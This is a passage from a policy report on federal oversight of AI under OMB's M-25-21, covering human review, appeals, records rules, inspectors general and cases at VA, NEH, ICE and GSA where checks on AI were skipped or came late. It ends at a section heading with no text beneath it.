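Rojas's point about the workload is reasonable. If software handles 10,000 applications a week and a reviewer spends three minutes on each, the agency needs 500 hours of review a week, or more than 12 full-time employees. Reviewing a random sample of 500 would take only 25 hours and give a reasonable estimate of the error rate. But if 5% of the decisions are wrong, the sample would contain only about 25 of the 500 errors, and the review would not help the other 475 people. For many benefits programs, a better compromise would be for a person to review every refusal and only a sample of the approvals.

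Reviewers also miss errors, especially once they trust the software. An agency can measure this by planting known errors in the cases they review. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors, about 2% of cases would probably still be wrong after review. M-25-21 requires agencies to assess the people who operate high-impact AI, and a test like this would be one way to do it.

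Some AI systems have to act before a person can approve the action. OMB gives the example of an AI safety mechanism that has to act immediately to prevent harm. The agency still has to decide who will oversee the system and be accountable for what it does.

### Appeals by the people affected

Appeals correct errors only in the cases that people bring. Under M-25-21, an agency can extend an existing appeals process to decisions made with AI, which saves money and gives people a procedure that their advocates may already know. People also have to be able to realistically use the process.

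In Idaho, one of two program managers first reviewed the file and could raise a budget only if the participant's "health and safety" required it, a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. If the manager refused, the participant learned of the refusal but not the reason. A hearing officer could send a disputed care plan back for another review but could not change the budget.

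Participants also couldn't use the assessor's scoring booklet at a hearing, because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential. The assessor copied scores by hand from many pages of the booklet onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Without the booklet, a participant couldn't prove that the assessor had copied or judged something wrongly.

Most participants needed help to appeal. A service coordinator testified that none of her clients could appeal alone and that most couldn't read the notice. A hearing usually took two to four hours, and gathering documents beforehand took many more. The state did not specifically pay anyone to do this work. In 2015, 859 participants had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them. When a lawyer asked how the state made sure such people could appeal if nobody volunteered to help, the program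 manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

A small number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that a system works, especially now that agencies don't have to tell people that AI contributed to a decision against them.

The court ordered Idaho to give reasons, define its standard and secure a competent helper for each participant before confirming a cut. It acknowledged that writing the standard would cost something but expected clearer rules to offset the expense by shortening hearings, so the added procedure could have saved time in this case.

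### Records for later audits

An appeal, audit or lawsuit may depend on output an employee received from an AI system months earlier. In August 2026, the National Archives, which regulates federal recordkeeping, issued its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under this guidance, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. A prompt or output can become one through what staff do with it, such as relying on it for a decision, sharing it with colleagues or saving it in an agency system for official use.

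| Material | Likely status |
|---|---|
| AI research results that nobody uses | Not a record |
| Private meeting notes that an employee doesn't share | Not a record |
| Prompts saved in an agency system and used for official business | Record |
| Outputs saved in an agency system and used for official business | Record |
| A log of an employee's AI use, kept only in the AI system | Not a record |
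| The same log, if the agency captures it for an investigation | Record |
| Code or a model written for the agency | Record |
| An ordinary commercial product such as ChatGPT | Not a record |

Agencies can destroy some AI records quickly. A "transitory" record is one the agency needs for less than 180 days and not to meet any legal or financial obligation. Staff can destroy it when they no longer need it. An "intermediary" record is one staff use to create a later record, and they can destroy it as soon as the later record exists.

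The intermediary category could make auditing harder. Suppose an employee uses an AI summary of a medical file to write a letter refusing benefits. The summary is probably a record because the employee relied on it, but the agency might class it as an intermediary record and delete it once the letter is finished. An auditor could then compare the letter with the medical file, but couldn't tell whether an omission came from the AI or the employee. If the agency also didn't note which version of the commercial model it used, the auditor may be unable to recreate the summary.

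Agencies have good reason to keep such summaries. The National Archives also tells them that their policies must allow proper scrutiny by Congress and protect the legal rights of the people affected. Its guidance does not cover the separate duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. But each agency decides what counts as a record, and neither of the guidance's two worked scenarios involves a claim for benefits or a job application.

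Keeping every prompt and output would be impractical. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reported that more than 3.4 million people across government were using AI under GSA's OneGov deals in May 2026. Most of their prompts would be useless to an auditor. An agency could instead keep the input, output and model version whenever AI contributes to a decision about a particular person, at least until the deadlines for appeals and lawsuits have passed.

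### Inspectors general and congressional auditors

Inspectors general can examine internal files that the public never sees, and they don't have to wait for a harmed person to complain. But they need to be able to criticize an agency without losing their jobs.

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, by the count in American Oversight's *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the White House sent a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", although the law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason for each removal. Eight of those dismissed sued, including the inspectors general of the Agriculture Department, Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration.

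Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that the president had violated the law, but she refused to reinstate the plaintiffs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She reasoned that losing 30 days of work was not irreparable harm and that the president could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. She paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a dispute about the Federal Trade Commission.

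On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held six to three that Congress cannot prevent the president from removing the commission's members without cause (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the decision does not directly address lower-ranking officers but makes similar arguments about them possible. The decision may not settle the inspectors general's case, because the law they rely on requires the president to give notice and reasons for a removal but doesn't limit those reasons. In July 2026, Reyes told both sides to prepare for a ruling on the remaining claims. The plaintiffs had asked for back pay.

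The dismissals did not end critical audits of AI. The Small Business Administration lost its inspector general in January 2025, but the inspector general's office still issued the September 2026 advisory criticizing the agency's handling of high-impact AI. However, any inspector general now knows that the president can dismiss one unlawfully and that a court might not reverse the dismissal. *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that former leaders of the inspectors general's council, which the administration has also targeted, have recommended reforms.

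GAO works for Congress, so the president's dismissals did not affect it. But it depends on others to act on its findings, and the Senate chose not to end Medicare's WISeR model after GAO's decision.

### What a harmed person can use in court

OMB's memoranda are instructions within the executive branch, so they give the public no enforceable rights. OMB states this in a footnote that is mainly about what should happen if a court blocks part of M-25-21, so it anticipated possible litigation. A person harmed by an untested system can cite the missing test as evidence of carelessness, but must base the claim on another law.

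**Due process.** The Constitution requires fair procedures before the government takes away someone's liberty or property, which can include benefits the person already receives. To decide what procedures are required, courts weigh what the person could lose, the risk of error and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. The Idaho participants won on due process grounds, and the same principle applies to federal agencies. It helps rejected job applicants less because they usually have no property right in a job they don't yet hold.

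Under the Administrative Procedure Act, people can ask a court to set aside a final agency decision that is arbitrary or unlawful. The court generally reviews the agency's file, so the case can be harder to decide if the file lacks the AI's output. If the challenger wins, the court often sends the decision back to the agency. The Act doesn't provide money damages.

The **Privacy Act** lets US citizens and permanent residents seek to correct federal records about themselves. They can also sue if an agency decides against them because it didn't keep their records accurate enough for a fair decision. To win damages, they must show an intentional or willful violation and an actual loss. Agencies can exempt many law enforcement files from parts of the Act, and most visa applicants can't use it.

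These claims take time and money. In Idaho, 16 people sued on behalf of about 3,600, and the court awarded their lawyers $400,234 for the first four years of work. Few people could pay that much to contest one decision.

The court protected the participants' budgets fairly quickly but had much less success in getting the tool replaced. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* says the parties settled in 2016 and the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. By its account, updated in November 2025, the state still had no fair new system. Idaho considered one replacement whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from seeing the manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, a judge ruled that withholding the manual even during appeals "defies logic".

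### Harms that later checks can't undo

How much an agency can rely on later checks depends on what a mistake would do.

| Harm | What a later correction can restore | What it can't restore |
|---|---|---|
| A cut in benefits | The budget and sometimes the missing money | Care the person went without |
| A wrongly rejected job application | A fresh review or a chance at another vacancy | Usually the original job, once someone else has it |
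| A wrongful arrest | Freedom, and possibly compensation | Time in custody |
| Leaked personal data | Security for the data that remains | The secrecy of what intruders copied |

Idaho could put money back into a person's budget, but it couldn't make up for the help with bathing that the person had already missed. The woman Mobile Fortify misidentified could not have appealed before officers detained her. After the OPM breach, employees could change their passwords, but not the names of their relatives or the past troubles listed in their background files.

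The number of people affected also grows while an agency waits for its next check. If software makes 5,000 decisions a day and 2% are wrong, a monthly review could come after 3,000 mistakes. The agency may then have to find and contact everyone affected, which is expensive even if it can fully repair the harm.

Agencies can sometimes learn from real use of an AI system while keeping its mistakes reversible. A benefits agency could run new software on current cases for several months while employees continue to make the decisions, then compare the software's results with theirs. After launch, it could leave existing benefits in place until a person has confirmed each proposed cut. But when immigration officers use a face-scanning app to decide whom to detain, a later check cannot prevent the first wrongful detention.

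## Cases where checks were skipped or came late

Journalists, auditors and a federal judge have documented several cases since 2025 in which federal officials used AI with little or no prior checking. People lost money or services in some of these cases, and nobody has found any harm in others.

A missing check could have prevented a harm only if it would have revealed the fault in time and someone had the power to act on it. The 2015 theft of OPM's data is a doubtful example, because the intruders were already inside its systems when the inspector general suggested a shutdown. Arkansas's home-care formula is a better example, because nurses could have objected to it if the state had disclosed it. The agency's own account also matters, because it may show that a later check caught the error.

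### Contract cuts at Veterans Affairs

In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, wrote a program to pick out contracts that VA could do without. He had no background in health care or government. He started on March 17 and finished a first version the next day, using AI to help write the code. A February executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants, and Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in that time. (VA puts the number at 76,000.)

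According to ProPublica's separate analysis of the code, the program gave an AI model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which contain little more than summary information. The model extracted details such as the contract's value, and the program labeled the contract "MUNCHABLE" if the model rated the service as one VA didn't need. Lavingia told the model to spare direct patient care but didn't explain how VA works or which contracts the law requires. The model marked a core part of VA's purchasing system as munchable. It also valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

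A short test would have exposed the wrong values, because the correct ones were in public databases. Even without a comparison, an employee scrolling through the results might have questioned why a thousand contracts were listed at the same value. It is harder to test whether a contract is essential, but VA could have asked the hospitals and laboratories that used 100 flagged contracts what they would do without them.

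The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that contracting experts and senior staff review each contract several times before canceling it, and that VA makes a contingency plan before ending any service it can't provide itself. Lavingia said that VA staff corrected his program's errors and that no contract ended without human review. He also said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

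It is unclear how careful the human review was. VA employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, some employees had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited their justification to 255 characters.

ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that VA had canceled. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another was for analyzing blood samples for a research project. But these cancellations are weak evidence that the program influenced VA's decisions. VA said it had canceled nearly 600 contracts, or about 0.8% of the total. Two dozen of the 2,000 flagged contracts is about 1.2%, only slightly more than one would expect if staff had ignored the list.

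The real overlap could be much larger, because VA has not given Congress a reliable list of the contracts it canceled. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee counted 655, dozens more than VA had disclosed.

OMB's safeguards might not have applied to this program even if DOGE had followed them closely, because canceling a laboratory contract affects patients only indirectly. An agency can therefore use AI to decide what to cut without having to test the AI first.

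### Grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities

In May 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that DOGE had unlawfully canceled more than 1,400 research and education grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). The ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), drew on internal emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. As a result, far more is known about how officials used AI here than in most such cases.

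Normally, panels of outside experts assess an NEH grant application, staff make a recommendation, a council of presidential appointees advises, and the chair decides. Congress wrote the council's role into law. The agency had rarely canceled a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for roughly two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cases, and his examples involved recipients who broke the grant's terms.

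In early 2025, NEH staff rated existing grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and similar subjects that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had experience in government or grant administration. Fox took the grants that staff had rated "not applicable" and pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes-or-no answer and an explanation of under 120 characters.

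Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for a project to digitize old books with movable flaps, because this would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations, but he could see that some made no sense. On April 1, 2025, he emailed Fox to ask that any grant whose explanation showed no connection to DEI be spared, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request. DOGE drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

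Several scholars had planned their work around the grants. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, said NEH required her to take a year's leave for a $60,000 grant, but DOGE canceled the grant before it began. The court temporarily blocked the cancellations later in 2025, but its final ruling came 13 months after the letters announcing them.

Testing ChatGPT's answers would probably not have saved the grants. NEH's staff had already concluded that these projects had nothing to do with DEI, so Fox already had a better answer when he used ChatGPT to look for a different one. McDonald then pointed out the errors himself. NEH officials had the information they needed but could not stop the process. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE moved quickly to keep government employees from "dragging their feet". He also admitted that Fox told McDonald they were under pressure "from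 the top" just to hurry him.

Greater accuracy would not have made the cancellations lawful either. McMahon held that they violated the First Amendment by punishing viewpoints, violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and exceeded DOGE's authority. Even with a perfect classifier, DOGE would have been punishing the same viewpoints. A legal review might have caught these problems, if DOGE had been willing to accept its conclusions.

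*Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026) reports that the government argued it was lawfully carrying out the president's orders and reducing spending. The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. The judge rejected this, and the Miami Herald quotes her finding of "not a scintilla of evidence" that DOGE employees meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense.

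The public might never have learned about ChatGPT's part in the decision without the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record, and none mentioned AI. After the judge ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more.

### Training for immigration officers

ICE used AI in the fall of 2025 to sort new recruits' résumés. Recruits with law enforcement experience could take a four-week online course, while everyone else needed an eight-week in-person course covering immigration law and firearms. According to The Independent, two sources told NBC News that the tool put every applicant with the word "officer" in their résumé on the shorter course, including people such as compliance officers and those who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers.

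The Daily Beast reports that the tool classified most new applicants as experienced law enforcement officers. An error that common is easy to find by reading a small sample of résumés. If half the people on the short course were there by mistake, someone at ICE who read 20 of their résumés would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of missing the problem. If only one in ten were there by mistake, the chance of finding at least one error would still have been about 88%.

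Public accounts leave open whether ICE tested the tool at all. It could have argued that the tool was not high-impact, since it chose a training course and did not decide whom to hire. But the test would have taken perhaps an hour, and the tool affected who would carry a gun without in-person training. An agency has good reason to do a check that cheap whatever label the tool has. (This may not be the résumé-screening tool that ICE has since retired, which went into use only in January 2026.)

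The officials who described the error did not know how many recruits it affected, according to Gizmodo. They said ICE's field offices give new officers more instruction before sending them out, and that the recruits on the wrong course likely received further training. If so, that training served as a later check and limited the damage.

The error became public during an outcry over the death of Renee Nicole Good, whom an ICE officer shot in Minneapolis. NBC reported, in an article the AI Incident Database reproduces, that the officer had more than ten years' experience at ICE and would not have gone through the AI screening.

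ICE also shortened its training deliberately. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that the agency had cut its program from roughly ten weeks to six and, according to a unit chief, sent recruits to training before verifying their identities and criminal histories. News accounts differ on the length of the standard course. So even if a poorly trained officer hurt someone, the AI error might not have contributed. ICE said it lengthened its academy classes in July 2026 and told past graduates to attend additional training.

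### Chatbots in veterans' hospitals

VA gives its staff two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, and allows them to use both with patient information. Doctors and nurses paste in clinical details and ask for a draft note or a summary. In a short January 2026 memo, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the VA Office of Inspector General warned that this could endanger patients.

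The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) presented the evidence in June. VA had not classified either chatbot as high-impact, so it did not have to apply the minimum practices. It treated Ambient AI Scribe, a more specialized product it was also testing, very differently.

| | Ambient AI Scribe | VA GPT and Copilot Chat |
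|---|---|---|
| Use in clinics | Listens to a visit and drafts the note | Draft notes and summaries from text that staff paste in |
| Stage | Pilot | Available to VA staff generally |
| Classification | High-impact | Not high-impact |
| Minimum practices | Applied | Not required |

VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and said users were responsible for how they used them. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text that may go into a patient's medical record. Of the 135 staff-shared prompts they examined, 79 were for clinical work, including 56 for writing clinical notes. VA did not check what these prompts produced.

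One leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "minimize unnecessary levels of bureaucratic oversight" and to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This is unusually direct evidence that the White House's instructions on speed influenced a decision about safeguards. The inspectors agreed that the leader's view matched part of M-25-21 but thought it neglected the memorandum's requirement to manage risks in proportion to their size.

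Testing would probably have found errors. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical notes in which the AI fabricated 1.5% of its output and left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences. Left uncorrected, 44% of the fabrications could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The study didn't test VA's chatbots, and a doctor who reads a draft carefully will catch some mistakes. VA could have measured its chatbots' error rates by running the most popular prompts on past visits and comparing the results with the original records.

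The inspectors found no patient harmed by the chatbots. They searched VA's medical error reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. Task & Purpose notes that the January memo contained no specific cases either. According to Citizen Portal, Charles Worthington of VA told lawmakers that staff who use the chatbots reported in surveys that they save more than two hours a week, though people may overestimate how much time a tool saves them.

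VA adopted its chatbots quickly, and nobody has found serious harm from them. The failure to find any is poor evidence that they are safe, because the reporting form had no category for AI and VA does not label notes that AI helped write. If a chatbot left an allergy out of a summary and the patient received the wrong drug, staff would probably report a medication error, and nobody might trace it to the chatbot.

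VA accepted two of the inspectors' three recommendations and agreed in principle with the third. It plans to define which clinical uses are allowed and to require testing, impact assessments and monitoring. The target date is April 2027, 15 months after the January memo. VA is also working to add AI to the error-reporting system.

Agencies could handle low-risk tasks with lighter checks, like those the inspectors used in their own work. The inspectors used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents, but only with prompts that others had already evaluated, and they checked the results against the originals. They considered this use not high-impact because they did not base any decision principally on the AI's output.

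### Grok's approval for government use

GSA did check Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, but critics doubt that the check was good enough.

In the summer of 2025, GSA was expected to offer Grok to agencies alongside products from OpenAI and Anthropic. The plan fell through after Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages, according to early reports cited by Datamation. About two months later, in September, GSA (2025) announced an 18-month agreement that gave agencies access to Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents per organization.

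An official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* that GSA's AI safety team had tested Grok 4 and concluded that it met the agency's guidelines. GSA tests each family of models with sets of questions, and a safety board decides whether the results meet its standards. The agency also said that it had tried to find the root cause of Grok's problems and was still monitoring the models.

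More than 30 advocacy groups argued in a letter to OMB that using Grok conflicted with the government's own efforts to keep ideological bias out of AI. Their concern was reasonable, since a company that lets its chatbot praise Hitler in public may have poor quality control in general. But Grok's public messages are weak evidence of how often it would make mistakes in routine government work. Outsiders would need to see the questions and passing scores to judge GSA's tests.

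Even a good central test can't replace testing an AI system for its particular use. GSA can test whether Grok produces hateful text, but an agency that wants to screen résumés with it still needs to test how many qualified applicants it would miss. Agencies might skip that second test because they assume GSA has already done it.

In May 2026, the government expanded another kind of testing. The Commerce Department signed agreements with xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft to test powerful models so that officials could understand their security implications before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreement with xAI came more than seven months after GSA began offering Grok. GSA and Commerce were looking for different problems, so the timing doesn't show that GSA's earlier tests were inadequate.

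### The limits of case evidence

Failures attract more attention than successes. Few reporters would write about an employee who got an accurate meeting summary from AI, so a handful of bad cases can't show how often fast adoption goes wrong.

Some failures also stay hidden, especially where agencies keep poor records or refuse to share them. GAO reviewed DOGE's access to data at six agencies but could not establish how extensive that access was or whether security rules were followed, according to *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Two of the agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate. The absence of a known incident at those agencies is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong, though the gaps in GAO's review don't show that anyone misused the data.

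The cases also lack a comparison group. To learn what a safeguard achieves, an agency would have to compare similar tools with and without it. VA comes close to this because it applied the minimum practices to the AI scribe but not to the chatbots. If VA labeled the notes written with each tool, reviewers could check 1,000 from each and count the serious errors. But the scribe is different software from the chatbots, and doctors may use it for different patients. VA could get a fairer comparison by introducing tested prompts at half its hospitals first, then comparing their error rates with those at the other half.

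Poor management can cause both the skipped check and the harm. An official in a hurry may write careless instructions for the AI, skip the test and ignore colleagues who object. If the test were mandatory, the same official might rush through it or disregard the result, as Fox and Cavanaugh disregarded McDonald. Mandatory tests are more likely to help where staff made an honest mistake and would have wanted to correct it, which may have been true of ICE's résumé tool.

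Routine audits avoid part of the selection problem because auditors can start with a list of AI systems instead of a known disaster. In September 2026, the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found inconsistencies in how the agency tracks data-quality checks for high-impact AI, according to *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026). The IRS has hundreds of uses of AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026). Such findings are better evidence of how often agencies skip steps, but they don't show whether taxpayers were harmed as a result. To find out, auditors would also have to compare the errors made by systems the IRS had assessed with those made by systems it had not.

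## What procedure costs and how it can be shortened

Agencies also harm people without AI, by deciding slowly or wrongly. Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, gave the Senate error rates for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps people with low incomes buy food, in *Jennifer Pahlka on harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience* (2024). About one in six of the program's eligibility decisions is substantively wrong, and the error rate is 44% if procedural mistakes count too. Stanford RegLab (2023), a research group that works with agencies on AI, reported in a letter to OMB that the share of unemployment claims paid on time fell from 97% to below 60% during the pandemic. Pahlka also signed that letter. If AI could shorten those delays or prevent those errors, every month an agency spends reviewing it prolongs the harm.

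### The argument against adding procedure

Bagley (2019), a law professor at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Procedure Fetish* that American law has come to treat procedure as good in itself. Writers including Ezra Klein and Pahlka have since taken up his argument, according to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a policy institute.

When Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, an agency could satisfy it with a brief notice and a short explanation of its rule. Courts later demanded detailed notices and replies to every important comment, while Congress and several presidents added reviews of costs, paperwork and effects on small businesses. Each requirement may be defensible on its own, but together they take up staff time and can stop an agency from acting at all.

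Bagley also argues that equal rights to take part favor whoever can afford to use them. He cites a study of 40 rules in which businesses sent nine times as many comments as public interest groups. In another study, of 90 rules on toxic air pollution, industry sent 81% of the comments and public interest groups sent 4%. Bagley himself counted 106 reported cases challenging federal rules in Washington's federal courts in 2015 and 2016. Regulated companies or their trade associations brought 66 of them, and public interest groups took part in 30.

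These figures show who uses the procedures, but removing the procedures might not help the public. In the air pollution study, industry submitted about 20 times as many comments as public interest groups, but had 170 times as many meetings, calls and letters with the agency before it published its proposals. The imbalance was greatest at this earlier stage, which has the fewest formal rules. Bagley answers that strict court review pushed the real negotiations there, because an agency that changes a published proposal too much has to start again.

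Bagley concedes that procedures bring benefits, and that there is little good evidence on how most of them affect the balance between efficiency, rights and accountability. He criticizes procedure that the law imposes, since an agency can drop a rule it made for itself. OMB's minimum practices for AI fall between the two, because an agency can't drop them but OMB can rewrite them without Congress. Kovacs (2019), in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, points out that Bagley discusses what the law ought to require, and that the Administrative Procedure Act still sets the actual requirements.

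Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, explains how a sensible rule can turn into a bad one as it passes down through an agency. Her main example is the federal information security law. It offers about 300 security controls, and a team is supposed to choose the ones that suit its system. But several layers of managers must approve the launch, and most of them can't judge which controls matter. A compliance officer who lets a team skip 35 irrelevant controls risks blame if something goes wrong and gains nothing if the launch goes well. So the team has to implement and document all 300. Pahlka says this delays the launch by months or even years and takes time away from testing that would make the system safer.

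She describes what government technologists routinely experience, but she doesn't count how many agencies work this way. OPM had the opposite problem when it let its security authorizations lapse. But her account explains how an agency can produce a large file of unnecessary security documents and still have a poorly secured system.

Pahlka expected the same thing to happen to the Biden administration's AI rules. The Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s, and she asked how anyone could opt out of that or appeal the result. Ho and Bagley (2024) had raised the same example in *Runaway Bureaucracy Could Make Common Uses of AI Worse, Even Mail Delivery*. OMB has since answered much of this objection in M-25-21, which has no opt-out requirement, and reading an address is hardly a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. Overcaution among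 officials is harder to fix by memorandum. Pahlka describes a health policymaker who heard that AI was risky and told researchers that certain programs could not use "algorithms", which would have ruled out ordinary data analysis. The error was eventually corrected.

### Weighing a delay against a mistake

The public's loss when an agency delays AI is hard to estimate because good measurements of the benefits are scarce. Stanford RegLab points to better search at the Patent and Trademark Office, software that spots errors in draft decisions at the Social Security Administration, and help with complex medical records at the Labor Department. It describes these as demonstration projects with strong potential, which is weaker evidence than a measured gain. RegLab has also worked with the Labor Department on a randomized test of how claims examiners work with an AI system, which is a more convincing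 method.

With such measurements, an agency could work out how long a review should last. Suppose it decides 100,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 5,000 people. New software would cut that number to 4,000, but there is a one-in-ten chance that it has a hidden fault, which would raise the number to 10,000 for a year before anyone noticed. If the software is sound, a six-month review leads to about 500 wrongful refusals that the software would have prevented. Skipping the review creates a one-in-ten chance of 5,000 extra wrongful refusals, which is also 500 on average, so the review is barely worthwhile. A one-month review that finds the same fault would lead to only about 80 wrongful refusals, so it would be clearly worthwhile.

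### How much of the delay comes from AI safeguards

Brookings interviewed 11 current and former employees of eight agencies and combined their accounts with job listings, inventories and public comments. It names five main obstacles to AI adoption: too few specialists, a risk-averse culture, slow purchasing, inflexible budgets and public distrust. Eleven people are a small sample, and technologists who want to launch things may notice delays more than the errors those delays prevent.

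Brookings also found that nearly 60% of AI uses with a reported stage were still in a pilot or an earlier phase. Projects may be stuck, or agencies may have started many new ones. A single inventory can't show how long a project has waited, and some pilots should end without a launch.

The seven minimum practices can explain only a small part of that 60%, because they apply only to high-impact uses, which are about one in eight of the total. Even if every high-impact use were still short of full deployment, they would make up only about a fifth of the unfinished projects. The practices could have a wider effect if officials avoid starting projects that might be high-impact, as OPM says some have done in hiring. But something else must be delaying tools that are clearly not high-impact, such as those that summarize meetings.

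Staff shortages are one likely cause. Brookings found that only about 1,600 of the more than 56,000 technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI skills. The government advertised 318 such jobs in 2024. From the start of 2025 to March 2026, it posted only 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. Many of the specialists it hired in 2024 were still on probation when the workforce cuts began, which made them easier to dismiss.

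The IRS is the clearest case of staff losses slowing AI adoption. The Washington Times (2026) reported GAO's finding that the agency's procurement office, which handles AI contracts, lost 40% of its staff in the spring of 2025. The chief technology officer suspended 10 of 11 projects after half the team left, and the research unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI. Waiving an impact assessment would not have restarted those projects. The cuts also weakened the agency's ability to oversee the AI it already had.

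Budgets and purchasing add more time. Agencies start planning a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, when they can't know what AI will be able to do or what it will cost. A special technology fund offers more flexible money, but applicants have to write extensive plans and usually repay the award. Pahlka told the Senate about a colleague who spent two hours trying to buy cloud computing, which is billed by use. The contracting officer compared it to ordering 100 sandbags and insisted on a fixed quantity.

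Agency officials told GAO that the obstacles to adopting generative AI included both compliance with federal policy and a lack of technical resources and money. *AI in government* (Lewis, 2026) puts more weight on excessive risk management, rigid hierarchies and offices that don't work together. Neither source estimates how much of the delay comes from safeguards.

Agencies are short of specialists partly because of hiring procedure, so procedure and staffing aren't separate causes. Jack Cable beat 600 other security researchers in a Pentagon contest to find software flaws, but a personnel officer who didn't recognize the programming terms on his résumé rejected him for a job there. Pahlka says he got the job only after senior officials intervened repeatedly. Her criticism of procedure is therefore strongest on hiring, buying and budgeting, and it gives much less support to cutting the tests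 agencies run before using AI on the public.

One procedure can delay another. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires agencies to get OMB's approval for some surveys. That approval can take six to nine months, which can delay the public feedback that M-25-21 calls for.

### Staff who use unapproved tools

A slow approval may not stop employees from using AI. They can open a public chatbot in a browser, leaving the agency with no contract with the chatbot's provider, no control over the data and no record for an auditor.

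In *Shadow AI in government*, Butler (2026) reports a Thomson Reuters survey in which about 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organization had not approved. She attributes this partly to long purchasing and approval cycles. Thomson Reuters sells software to professionals, so it benefits if agencies buy approved tools. The figure across all industries was higher, at 34%, which is a reason to doubt that government procedure is the main cause. Convenience may matter as much, since Gallup notes that these tools are cheap, widely available and easy to use without training.

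A Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including the United States, suggests that employers' support affects how they use AI. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) reports that more than 70% used AI, but only 18% thought their governments used it effectively. *Shadow AI Crisis*, an account of the same survey by the security vendor Kiteworks, reports that among enthusiastic users in workplaces with little support for AI, 64% used personal logins at work and 70% used AI without their manager knowing. Because the last two figures cover only this group across ten countries, they can't show how common these practices are in US agencies.

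Agencies can block the tools instead. TIGTA, the inspector general for the IRS, told the agency to search its network traffic for outside AI sites and restrict access to them, so that staff don't reveal confidential information. Blocking works less well if senior officials get around it. Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026) reports that the acting head of the government's cybersecurity agency used public ChatGPT for work in 2025, under a temporary exception to the agency's block.

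The best argument for quick approval is that staff need a safe alternative to AI tools they might otherwise install themselves. That justifies a fast security review of an office chatbot, but not skipping tests of software that recommends denying someone a benefit, since employees are unlikely to install that kind of software on their own.

### What the slow steps can buy

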